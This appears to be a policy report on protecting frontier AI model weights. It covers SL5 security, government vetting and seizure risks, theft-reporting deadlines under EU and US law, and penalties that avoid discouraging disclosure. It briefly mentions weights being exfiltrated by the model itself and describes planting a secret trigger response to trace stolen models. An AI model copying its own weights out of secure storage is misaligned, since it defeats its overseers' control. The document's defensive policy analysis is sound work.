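| Catching spies | Dismiss a suspect and call the authorities | Surveillance, searches and arrests |

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They see three ways to involve the government if the scheme proves too weak: classified contracts, information-sharing agreements, and new laws.

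A developer can partly make up for what it lacks. The draft emphasizes two-person approval because private vetting may miss a spy. If one vetted employee in 100 works for a foreign intelligence service, a randomly chosen pair consists of two spies only one time in 10,000. But a patient service would try to place two spies and get them on the same shift.

A government's intelligence gathering is harder for a company to replace. If a foreign service has recruited an engineer who does her job well and follows every rule, the developer may see nothing suspicious. A government might learn of her from an intercepted message or a defector, but a company would not have the same chance however much it spent on interviews.

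The evidence therefore indicates that SL5 probably requires government help. The argument needs the stronger claim that a private project can't reach SL5 without that help, which nobody has shown. RAND is similarly cautious about algorithmic secrets, saying that some measures at the top levels "might require government support and years of preparation".

Another weakness of the argument is that most states can provide little of this help. Few governments can certify encryption devices against the best attackers or supply OC5-level hackers. A developer in a small country might have its government's full support and still need help from a larger ally. SL5 seems to require the backing of a powerful state, or of a state that a powerful one is willing to help.

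### A centre that runs models but doesn't train them

RAND became more optimistic about one part of the problem two years after its first assessment. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for inference (running a model after training). RAND believes developers could build these facilities today with proven technologies.

The design divides the centre into strictly separated parts, with data diodes between some of them. Engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for moving data between the parts work as intended. They would also leave out every feature the centre doesn't need, as in Comer and Young's design.

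This works because inference repeats the same process for each question, using the same weights and software. In training, however, the weights change constantly, engineers fix code when a run goes wrong, and new data keeps arriving. RAND recommends its centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, rather than general use, because it has fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

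"Buildable today" also doesn't mean that anyone has built one. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, when engineers tend to discover which proven technologies don't work together.

Under a licence, the obvious way to use such a centre is to train the model at SL4 and move it there once it is finished. An invented example shows how much this would help. Suppose the model becomes dangerous three months before training ends, and the developer uses it for a year after training. The monthly chance of theft is 2 percent at the SL4 site and 0.2 percent in the secure centre.

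| Where the model spends the 15 months | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| All at SL4 | 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26% |
| Three months at SL4, then the secure centre | 1 − 0.98³ × 0.998¹², or about 8% |
| All at SL5, including training | 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3% |

Moving the model to the secure centre removes most of the risk, as long as the developer destroys or moves every copy saved during training. Most of the remaining risk comes from the three months before the move. The centre therefore makes SL5 more practical for using a model but leaves open whether SL5 is practical for training one, which is what the licence covers.

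Even afterwards, the centre is of limited use to a developer that wants the model to do AI research. The model could propose experiments from inside, but training its successor would need another site.

### Help, supervision and ownership

Even if SL5 needs a powerful state, the state doesn't have to own the project. It could help a private developer, for example by vetting its staff, and otherwise leave it alone. It could supervise the developer, with the right to inspect its sites and approve its security. Or it could own the facility and decide who works there.

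Governments already help in small ways. NIST, for example, has drafted a security analysis of AI data centres that any developer can use. This sort of help leaves developers as independent as before, but when the government vets their staff, it decides whom they can employ in sensitive jobs.

The American government supervises defence contractors closely without owning them. Lockheed Martin, a listed company, builds the F-35 fighter and handles highly classified information. The government clears its staff, approves the rooms where they work and inspects how they protect secrets. If foreigners gain too much influence over a contractor, the government can require changes as a condition of keeping its access. A private company can therefore have most of the advantages in the table if it accepts the conditions.

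Those conditions would suit a frontier AI developer less well than a defence contractor, whose main customer is the government. The developer may serve millions of people. It may also depend on researchers who aren't US citizens and so generally can't get American security clearances. Once its work became classified, it might be unable to discuss a safety problem with a foreign evaluator.

Neither government supervision nor government ownership guarantees secrecy. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted conspiring with hackers in China to steal data about military aircraft from American contractors, including Boeing. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A reviewer shouldn't treat state backing as evidence that a project meets SL5.

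Nuclear power offers another way to divide the work, because American operators need not design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a government or anyone else. The rule arose from a utility's plan to build reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. Paul Siegel objected that the design should take account of a possible attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission disagreed and adopted the rule in 1967. A federal court upheld it in 1968, and it is still in force.

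The commission reasoned that it was impractical for operators to protect a reactor against every modern weapon. A licensing body could likewise hold the developer responsible for stopping OC4 operations and the host state responsible for the additional protection that SL5 requires.

But a bombing is visible, and a state can deter it from outside the plant by threatening to retaliate. A theft of weights may leave no trace, and it takes place inside the developer's network. To stop it, the state would need access to that network, or at least detailed knowledge of it. An exemption like the nuclear one would also excuse the developer from defending against the attack that SL5 exists to stop. The licence would have to assign that duty to the state instead, with named tasks such as screening staff or testing the site. If the state didn't perform them, the reviewer would have to treat the site as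 below SL5, however well the developer had done its part.

### Who should build the first SL5 site?

The fullest case for state ownership is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year American programme. It would start with a feasibility study and small pilot centres for inference. The government would then work with companies to build full-scale SL5 facilities. It would own the facilities and partnerships would run them, much as the Department of Energy's laboratories work.

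Nevo's best argument is that if national security came to depend on these systems tomorrow, the United States would still be years from being able to protect them. A company that spent heavily on security before its rivals did would fall behind, so none will do it alone. Public funding would give the country a way to protect the systems if it turned out to need one. If it didn't, the money would be lost, but developers could have carried on as before in the meantime. The pilots could also take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous.

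Much of the programme could benefit private sites as well as state-owned ones. Nevo would have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret flaws, break-ins and insiders' logins. He would also have the government release technology that prevents hardware tampering, some of which officials have been reluctant to share. He cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for stricter vetting of private employees.

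The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* proposes that private developers lead the work on SL5. They would choose when to activate it, and the government would mainly contribute research partnerships and cooperation on security. This would keep more than one developer in the field, use the knowledge of the people who run the systems, and avoid waiting for a government to agree on a programme costing billions.

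Voluntary preparation may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably start to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A licence that made the spending compulsory for every developer would make the private route more plausible than it is today.

Belfield doubts that the choice will remain between private developers and a state. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need a five-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. If the frontier will consist of a few megaprojects anyway, he would rather have the United States and its allies run one jointly with companies than leave it to a technology giant or a single government. Such a project could concentrate training at heavily protected sites and make it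 harder for any one partner to misuse the result.

That is a good reply to the claim that a weaker security standard would keep the frontier open to small firms, but it is less convincing as a plan for secrecy. Every additional partner brings its own staff, politicians and intelligence services, and one disloyal official in any of them may be enough to cause a leak. China would also see an American-led project as a rival, not a neutral guardian of the technology. An international reviewer would then have to decide whether to refuse a licence to a project owned by its own most powerful members, and it would probably rarely do so.

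### The price of depending on a government

Critics first point to the power a government has over a developer that needs it. In June 2026, for example, the United States issued an export-control order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order barred every foreign national from the models, even those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

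*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the effect abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

That order concerned the use of models, not their security, and Anthropic wasn't relying on the government for an SL5 site. A developer that relied on the government for one would be in an even weaker position. If officials could withdraw its staff's clearances or its encryption devices, it would hesitate to challenge them in court. It might agree to surveillance or military work that it would otherwise refuse, and nobody outside would know that security had influenced the decision.

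RUSI calls this danger "capture". It also worries that once officials treat access to AI as a matter of national security, a small group will make decisions without the usual debate. RUSI objects to secret criteria, not to giving frontier AI some security attention. It contrasts the American scheme for examining models before release, which uses a classified threshold, with the European Union's published legal powers.

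This criticism holds for a secret arrangement between a government and its favourite developer, but it is much weaker against a licence with published rules. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help companies resist pressure, because they would no longer be negotiating alone. An international licence could set such a standard. For example, it could require a host state to offer the same vetting and testing to every applicant on its territory, and to give reasons before withdrawing them.

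### Who could afford SL5?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed estimate of what SL5 would cost. Nevo puts the full-scale facilities at "tens of billions", presumably in dollars, but gives no breakdown. The sum covers building data centres, which a developer would need even without SL5, so it doesn't show how much security adds to the cost. The number of facilities is also unclear. Using the figure as the price of a licence would be a mistake.

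Whatever SL5 costs, it would burden small developers most, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the project. A secure building needs guards at the door whether it holds a thousand chips or a million. If SL5 added $5 billion to every project, a developer spending $100 billion would pay 5 percent more, while one spending $5 billion would pay 100 percent more. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms and recommend matching requirements to a developer's risk and capacity.

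It makes more sense to match security requirements to a model's risk than to its developer's capacity, at least at the highest level. A small company with a very dangerous model needs the same protection as a large one, since its size wouldn't deter a thief. If the reviewer demanded SL5 only for models that could automate AI research or were similarly dangerous, a small developer of ordinary models would never have to pay for it.

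Small developers could also share a site. If five of them split the same 5 billion dollars, each would pay 1 billion, but they would accept the concentrated risk of any shared host.

Most countries don't train frontier models, for reasons that have little to do with security. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost grows by a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. A country that can't afford to train a frontier model at SL2 loses little if the reviewer requires SL5.

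A rich state without a strong intelligence service could build the data centre and still fail to get a licence, and so could a well-funded company whose government distrusts it. Both would have a fair complaint, particularly if only the states that wrote the standard could meet it.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries should seek guaranteed access, the ability to run models at home, and regional projects that pool resources, rather than train their own frontier models. A licence could include the guarantee of access. Other members could get a right to use licensed models, with notice and an appeal before anyone cuts them off, in exchange for accepting a rule that keeps them from training at the frontier. Without such a guarantee, it is hard to see why they would sign.

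### When the developer's own state wants the weights

So far this section has assumed that the state helps the developer. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign government that has to steal the weights in secret, but it warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

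Nearly everything in the right-hand column of the first table would give such a service a way in. Officials who grant staff their security clearances know which employees have debts. Government hackers who test the site learn where it is weak, and the people who certify the encryption devices may know how to read the traffic. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The agencies had weaknesses built into many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages.

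A state could obtain the model openly by using a new or existing law to order the developer to hand over a copy for its armed forces. This could happen even if the site had every SL5 measure in place, and the developer could truthfully report that nobody had broken in. But the result would look much like a theft to the other members of the licensing agreement, because a state would have a dangerous model outside the conditions of the licence.

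Nothing in the public record shows that the United States has taken a developer's weights in this way. The June 2026 order shows only how quickly a government can make a company obey. Other members would still be right to plan for such a seizure, and American officials would surely expect the same planning if the developer were Chinese.

The reviewer could make seizure harder by holding part of the key that decrypts stored weights. A common method divides a key into three parts and lets any two restore it. This would fail if the developer, the state and the reviewer each held one part, because the state could order the developer to surrender its part. Decryption would have to require the reviewer's part every time. Even then, this would protect only the stored copies, because a state that controls the building can still attack the running chips. It would also let the reviewer, an international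 body, stop a run by withholding its part, which few governments would accept.

Using equipment from several countries would help secure the links between sites. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices, and if they came from rival states, neither government could read the traffic without defeating a device it had not certified. Staff vetting is harder to divide between countries because no government will share its intelligence files with a rival.

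Even these measures lose much of their purpose in a state-owned project, because the state already has the weights. The licence could still require SL5 to keep out criminals and foreign intelligence services. But SL5 would not stop the state from misusing the model, so the licence would also need to limit how the model is used and allow foreign inspectors to check compliance.

How much this matters depends on what the members want from the licence. If they mainly fear that a dangerous model will spread to criminals and reckless governments, SL5 with state help may serve them well. Two rival powers might also accept it as protection against each other, with each assuming that the other's government can access the models its own developers build. SL5 with state help would not reassure a country that fears those two powers most.

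The reviewer should at least require an applicant for SL5 to declare every kind of help it receives from a government and what access that help gives the government. If a government team can log in to test the network, its members should be on the same access list as the developer's engineers.

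## Reporting a theft, and what happens to the licence

Someone may steal the weights despite the access list. The licence therefore has to state what the developer must report, how soon and to whom, and what the reviewer may then do about the training run.

### When a theft becomes reportable

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. What the developer sees first is usually an intruder, and it has to work out afterwards whether the intruder copied anything. A licence could deal with the possibilities like this:

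| Event | Example | Report to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted intrusion | A filter stops a deceptive email to an engineer | In a quarterly summary |
| Access near the weights | An intruder gets into the backup store, but complete logs show that no weights left | Within 72 hours |
| Suspected copying | An intruder gets into the backup store, and some of the logs are missing | Within 24 hours |
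| Confirmed copying | Police find part of the file on a server abroad | Within 24 hours, usually as an update |

A developer should have to report a theft once it reasonably believes that any of the weights have been copied without permission, or once it can't rule out copying after an intruder had the chance. Missing logs therefore count against the developer, which gives it a reason to keep good ones. Partial copies should count because a thief may collect the file in pieces. Encrypted copies should count too, since the thief may get the key later, and so should copies made by an employee or by the model itself.

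Action on the licence can't wait until a theft is confirmed, because it may never be. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder who entered 200 days ago, it has no record of the first 110 days. A skilled intruder may also have altered the records that remain. The best proof is the stolen copy, but a state that runs the model in secret won't show it to anyone. Fireworks took about a month to discover that criminals had reached its customers' models, and Microsoft still couldn't explain the loss of its signing key when investigators finished their report.

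### What the law already requires

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does theft count without further harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Five days | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| EU's NIS2 directive | A significant incident at a cloud host or data centre operator, among others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month more for a final report | The national cyber response team or authority | Yes, for the host. The rules don't name AI developers |
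| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No |

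The two American laws are narrow. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer that knows a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model does not have to report the theft until it leads to someone's injury or death. It is also unclear whether the law covers a copy saved partway through training, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

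An early version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's S6953-A, had a broader rule. It covered theft of weights, and even unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone had been hurt. The amendment that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has California's injury condition. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that the governor negotiated the amendment with lawmakers and that it brought the act closer to California's. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell, from 10 million dollars to 1 million.

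The EU's code comes closest to what a licence needs, because it defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. However, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as paraphrased in Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting*, lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but does not mention theft of weights. The code adopts the act's definitions, so a developer's lawyer could argue that a theft with no visible harm isn't a serious incident. The code is also voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A licence could settle the matter by stating that any theft of weights is a serious incident.

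NIS2 applies to the host. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) requires a cloud host to report when a suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality of data it stores or processes. A data centre operator must also report if someone compromises physical access to the building. So if thieves take weights from a rented European site, the host's first warning is due four days before the developer's report under the code.

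These deadlines are hard to compare because they start running at different moments. The host's starts once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. New York's can start with a reasonable belief, and the code's with a reasonably likely suspicion. A developer with five days from suspicion may therefore have to report before one with 72 hours from certainty. An international licence should start the reporting period at reasonable belief, even though this will cause some false alarms.

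### From the first alarm to the final report

In this hypothetical case, an American developer trains a two-terabyte model in a rented European data centre in 2028. The developer has signed the EU's code and holds an international licence that includes the 24-hour rule suggested above.

| Date | What happens | Who must report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Someone opens a decoy file in the backup store. The developer disconnects the store and saves the logs | Nobody yet |
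| 4 March, noon | The developer and host find that an intruder used a technician's login. Six days of logs are missing | Nobody yet, but the clocks start |
| 5 March, noon | The run is on hold | The developer tells the reviewer, and the host sends its NIS2 warning |
| 7 March, noon | The host makes a first assessment of the damage | The host sends its NIS2 notification |
| 9 March | Investigators question the technician | The developer sends its first report to the AI Office, with updates at least every four weeks |
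| 7 April | The investigation continues | The host sends a progress report in place of its final one |
| 20 April | A telecoms company's records show that 300 gigabytes left over six weeks | The developer updates the reviewer |
| 18 May | Police in another country find part of the file on a seized server | The developer tells the reviewer within 24 hours that someone copied the weights |
| 30 June | The last repair is complete | Nobody, but the deadlines for the final reports start |
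| 30 July | – | The host's final NIS2 report is due |
| 29 August | – | The developer's final report to the AI Office is due |

The NIS2 deadlines follow the directive's text as reproduced by Springlex (2022). The code gives the developer 60 days to file a final report after the incident is "resolved". An incident is resolved once the developer has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining risks, so a theft can count as resolved while the thief still has the model.

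The intruder took 15 percent of the file, more than the 10 percent that RAND treats as enough to be dangerous. The traffic averaged about 0.7 megabits per second, so nobody noticed it among the building's many fast connections. Confirmation came 76 days after the alarm. If the model's lead over freely available ones lasts four months, a developer that waited for confirmation would have left the theft unreported for almost two-thirds of the period when the stolen copy was most useful.

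The American states are absent from the table because nobody was hurt. Suppose that the thieves later use the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the connection on 20 September. It must then report to New York by 23 September, more than six months after the alarm, and to California by 5 October.

### Who should learn what

Reporting a theft is itself dangerous. Rival states can learn from the report that there is a stolen copy of the weights, which they might buy or steal from the thief. If the flaw that allowed the theft is still open, they may also learn how to steal the weights themselves. The report also warns the thief, who may then copy faster or destroy evidence.

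| Recipient | What it needs to know | What to hold back at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Which model, when, how much may have left, whether the way in is still open | The technical details, which experts can read on site |
| Host state | Whatever its police and counter-intelligence officers need to find the intruder | Everything beyond its legal entitlement, if its own services are suspects |
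| Other licence holders | The flawed product or the trick, and how to recognise it | The victim's name and the model |
| Public | Any danger that people can act on, and eventually the theft itself | The flaw, until everyone affected has had time to repair it |

The reviewer should confine the first notice to a duty officer and a few experts, because forwarding it to all member states would alert some of the most likely buyers of the stolen weights. Member states would reasonably object to being left out, since a government can't prepare for a threat it hasn't heard of. As a compromise, the reviewer could tell them within a day what kind of danger to prepare for, such as a wave of attacks on unpatched software, and name the developer and the model once the flaw that allowed the theft is fixed.

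Existing rules already restrict what the public learns about incidents. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In the EU, authorities may inform the public, or require the company to do so, when this is in the public interest, according to the Irish NCSC's *NIS 2 Incident Notification*. Companies must also tell an affected service's customers where appropriate. This matters here because the developer is the host's customer and might otherwise learn of a theft after everyone else.

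From 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of reported incidents without naming the companies. Leaving out names protects a company's identity when hundreds report. If only five developers hold licences, journalists who read "one theft in the second quarter" will call all five, and denials from four will identify the victim. A licensing body should assume that the victim's name will come out within days of any public statement, and should time the statement accordingly.

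The authority should also have to respond when a developer reports a theft. The NIS 2 directive, as reproduced in Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*, requires the authority to answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and to offer advice if the company asks for it. Developers have more reason to report early if they can expect useful help.

### What the reviewer can do to the licence

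Pausing the run is the most urgent measure. It prevents the thief from returning for a later, better version, provided the developer also encrypts its saved copies and takes them offline. But if the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a pause costs $4.8 million a day, or $144 million for 30 days. The reviewer could reduce this cost by letting the developer use the chips for work that needs no licence, as long as the intruder can't learn anything from it.

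Every reportable theft should lead to a new inspection. Brundage and colleagues similarly want serious incidents to trigger a new audit review. Inspectors should check how the intruder got in, and also check every other site with the same design or supplier, including other developers' sites.

If the inspection shows that the old security level was too low, the reviewer can require a higher one. The extra security may take years to build, and until then the developer could finish the run only at somebody else's site, if at all. Guarding the weights is still worthwhile after a theft, because one intelligence service having a copy is very different from several governments and a criminal gang having copies.

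A bar on new licences is better suited to problems with the company, such as managers who ignored repeated warnings, than to problems with one building. It lets the current training run continue but threatens the next one, which may be worth more.

Revocation ends the training run permanently, but the weights still exist. A developer that has lost its licence may also lose its investors and its best security staff, and if it goes bankrupt it is unlikely to protect the weights well. The reviewer should therefore decide, before revoking a licence, who will take custody of the copies or watch the developer destroy them.

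### What may still limit the harm

None of these measures can recall the stolen copy, so the harm now depends mostly on what others do in the following weeks.

The developer's one advantage is that it still has the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search widely used programs and report the flaws to their makers before the thief exploits them. It can't find everything the thief will find, since the two may search in different places. Still, the search gives hospitals and power companies a list of repairs they can act on, instead of a vague warning.

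Tracing where a stolen model runs is harder. Before a theft, a developer can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If an unfamiliar service later gives the same answer, it probably runs the stolen model or something derived from it. Retraining may remove this behaviour, and the developer cannot question a model running on a government's private machines. The method is most likely to catch a careless company that sells access to a stolen model.

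Chip controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model run at once, but they can't stop a thief from running one copy, because a two-terabyte model needs only about four servers. Running 100 copies would take about 400 servers, and a cloud company that checks its customers might notice an order that large. Chip controls, too, help mainly against criminals and smaller states, because a major power already has the chips.

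### Penalties that don't discourage reporting

The developer may be the only one who knows about a theft, so the reviewer depends on its honesty. Yet an honest report can be very expensive, since the 30-day pause costs 144 million dollars even if there is no fine. A company that cares only about money reports a theft when *F* < *qG*, where *F* is the cost of reporting, *q* is the chance that someone else would discover a concealed theft, and *G* is the penalty for concealment. If *q* is 10 percent, *G* would have to exceed 1.44 billion dollars. New York's maximum penalty for a first failure to report is 1 million dollars.

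A pause also makes good monitoring more expensive. If the chance of a theft is 10 percent, pauses would cost a developer that detects 30 percent of thefts an average of 4.3 million dollars, compared with 13 million for one that detects 90 percent. Heavy fines on developers for thefts would widen the gap, and the cheapest response for a developer would be to stop monitoring for them.

Leniency has the opposite problem. If nothing bad happens to a developer that loses its weights, it will spend too little on protecting them.

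Aviation has dealt with part of this problem for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may still find a violation but won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

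The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, pilots who turn out to be unqualified, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. The exception for accidents is awkward for a licensing body, because a theft of weights is more like a crash than a near miss. Strictly applied, the aviation precedent supports immunity for reporting an intruder who got near the weights, but not for reporting a theft.

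Aviation can exclude accidents from the protection it gives those who report, because nobody can hide a crashed airliner. The case for protection is stronger after a theft of model weights, which a developer can hide. Other work on AI incident reporting offers limited guidance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but leaves out attacks by outsiders. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers some reassurance but doesn't rule out a fine.

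The solution is to penalise missing defences and concealment, not the theft itself. Suppose a developer could save 100 million dollars by skipping a measure in its plan, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing. A fine above 200 million would make skipping it unprofitable on average. Because the fine applies whether or not a theft occurs, the developer gains nothing by failing to notice one. It also helps to raise *q*, the chance of discovery, for example by protecting and rewarding engineers who report a theft that their employer has hidden. If *q* rose from 10 to 50 percent, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from 1.44 billion dollars to 288 million.

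| | Reported the theft on time | Concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Had met its plan | No penalty. The run resumes once the site is secure enough | Revocation |
| Had missed parts of its plan | A reduced fine, and no new licence until inspectors confirm the repairs | Revocation, the full fine and a referral to prosecutors |

The reduced fine makes a negligent developer less tempted to stay silent about a theft, but some temptation would remain because the investigation would expose the developer's neglect.

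The reviewer should decide which row applies by checking whether the promised measures were in place, not by identifying the thief. A developer whose weights are stolen has reason to blame a state, and proof of this can take months or never arrive. The measures are easier to check, using the last inspection, the door logs and the sealed copy of the plan. One theft does not show that a developer broke its promise. RAND expects an SL4 system to stop most OC4 operations, not all of them, and a developer with an SL3 plan never promised to stop a state.

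A developer that met its plan may still have to stop training after a theft. The pause protects people from another theft, and they need that protection even if the developer was not at fault. If a developer's weights are stolen twice while it is meeting its plan, the reviewer can reasonably conclude that it can't guard them, much as the FAA can ground a pilot who is honest but unqualified.

The reviewer also has a conflict of interest after such a theft, because it approved the plan. It would be tempted to find a missing measure and blame the developer. The United States keeps its air accident investigators in an agency separate from the FAA, partly so that they can criticise the regulator. A licensing body would need equally independent investigators, who should be able to conclude that the developer met every licence condition and that the conditions were too weak.
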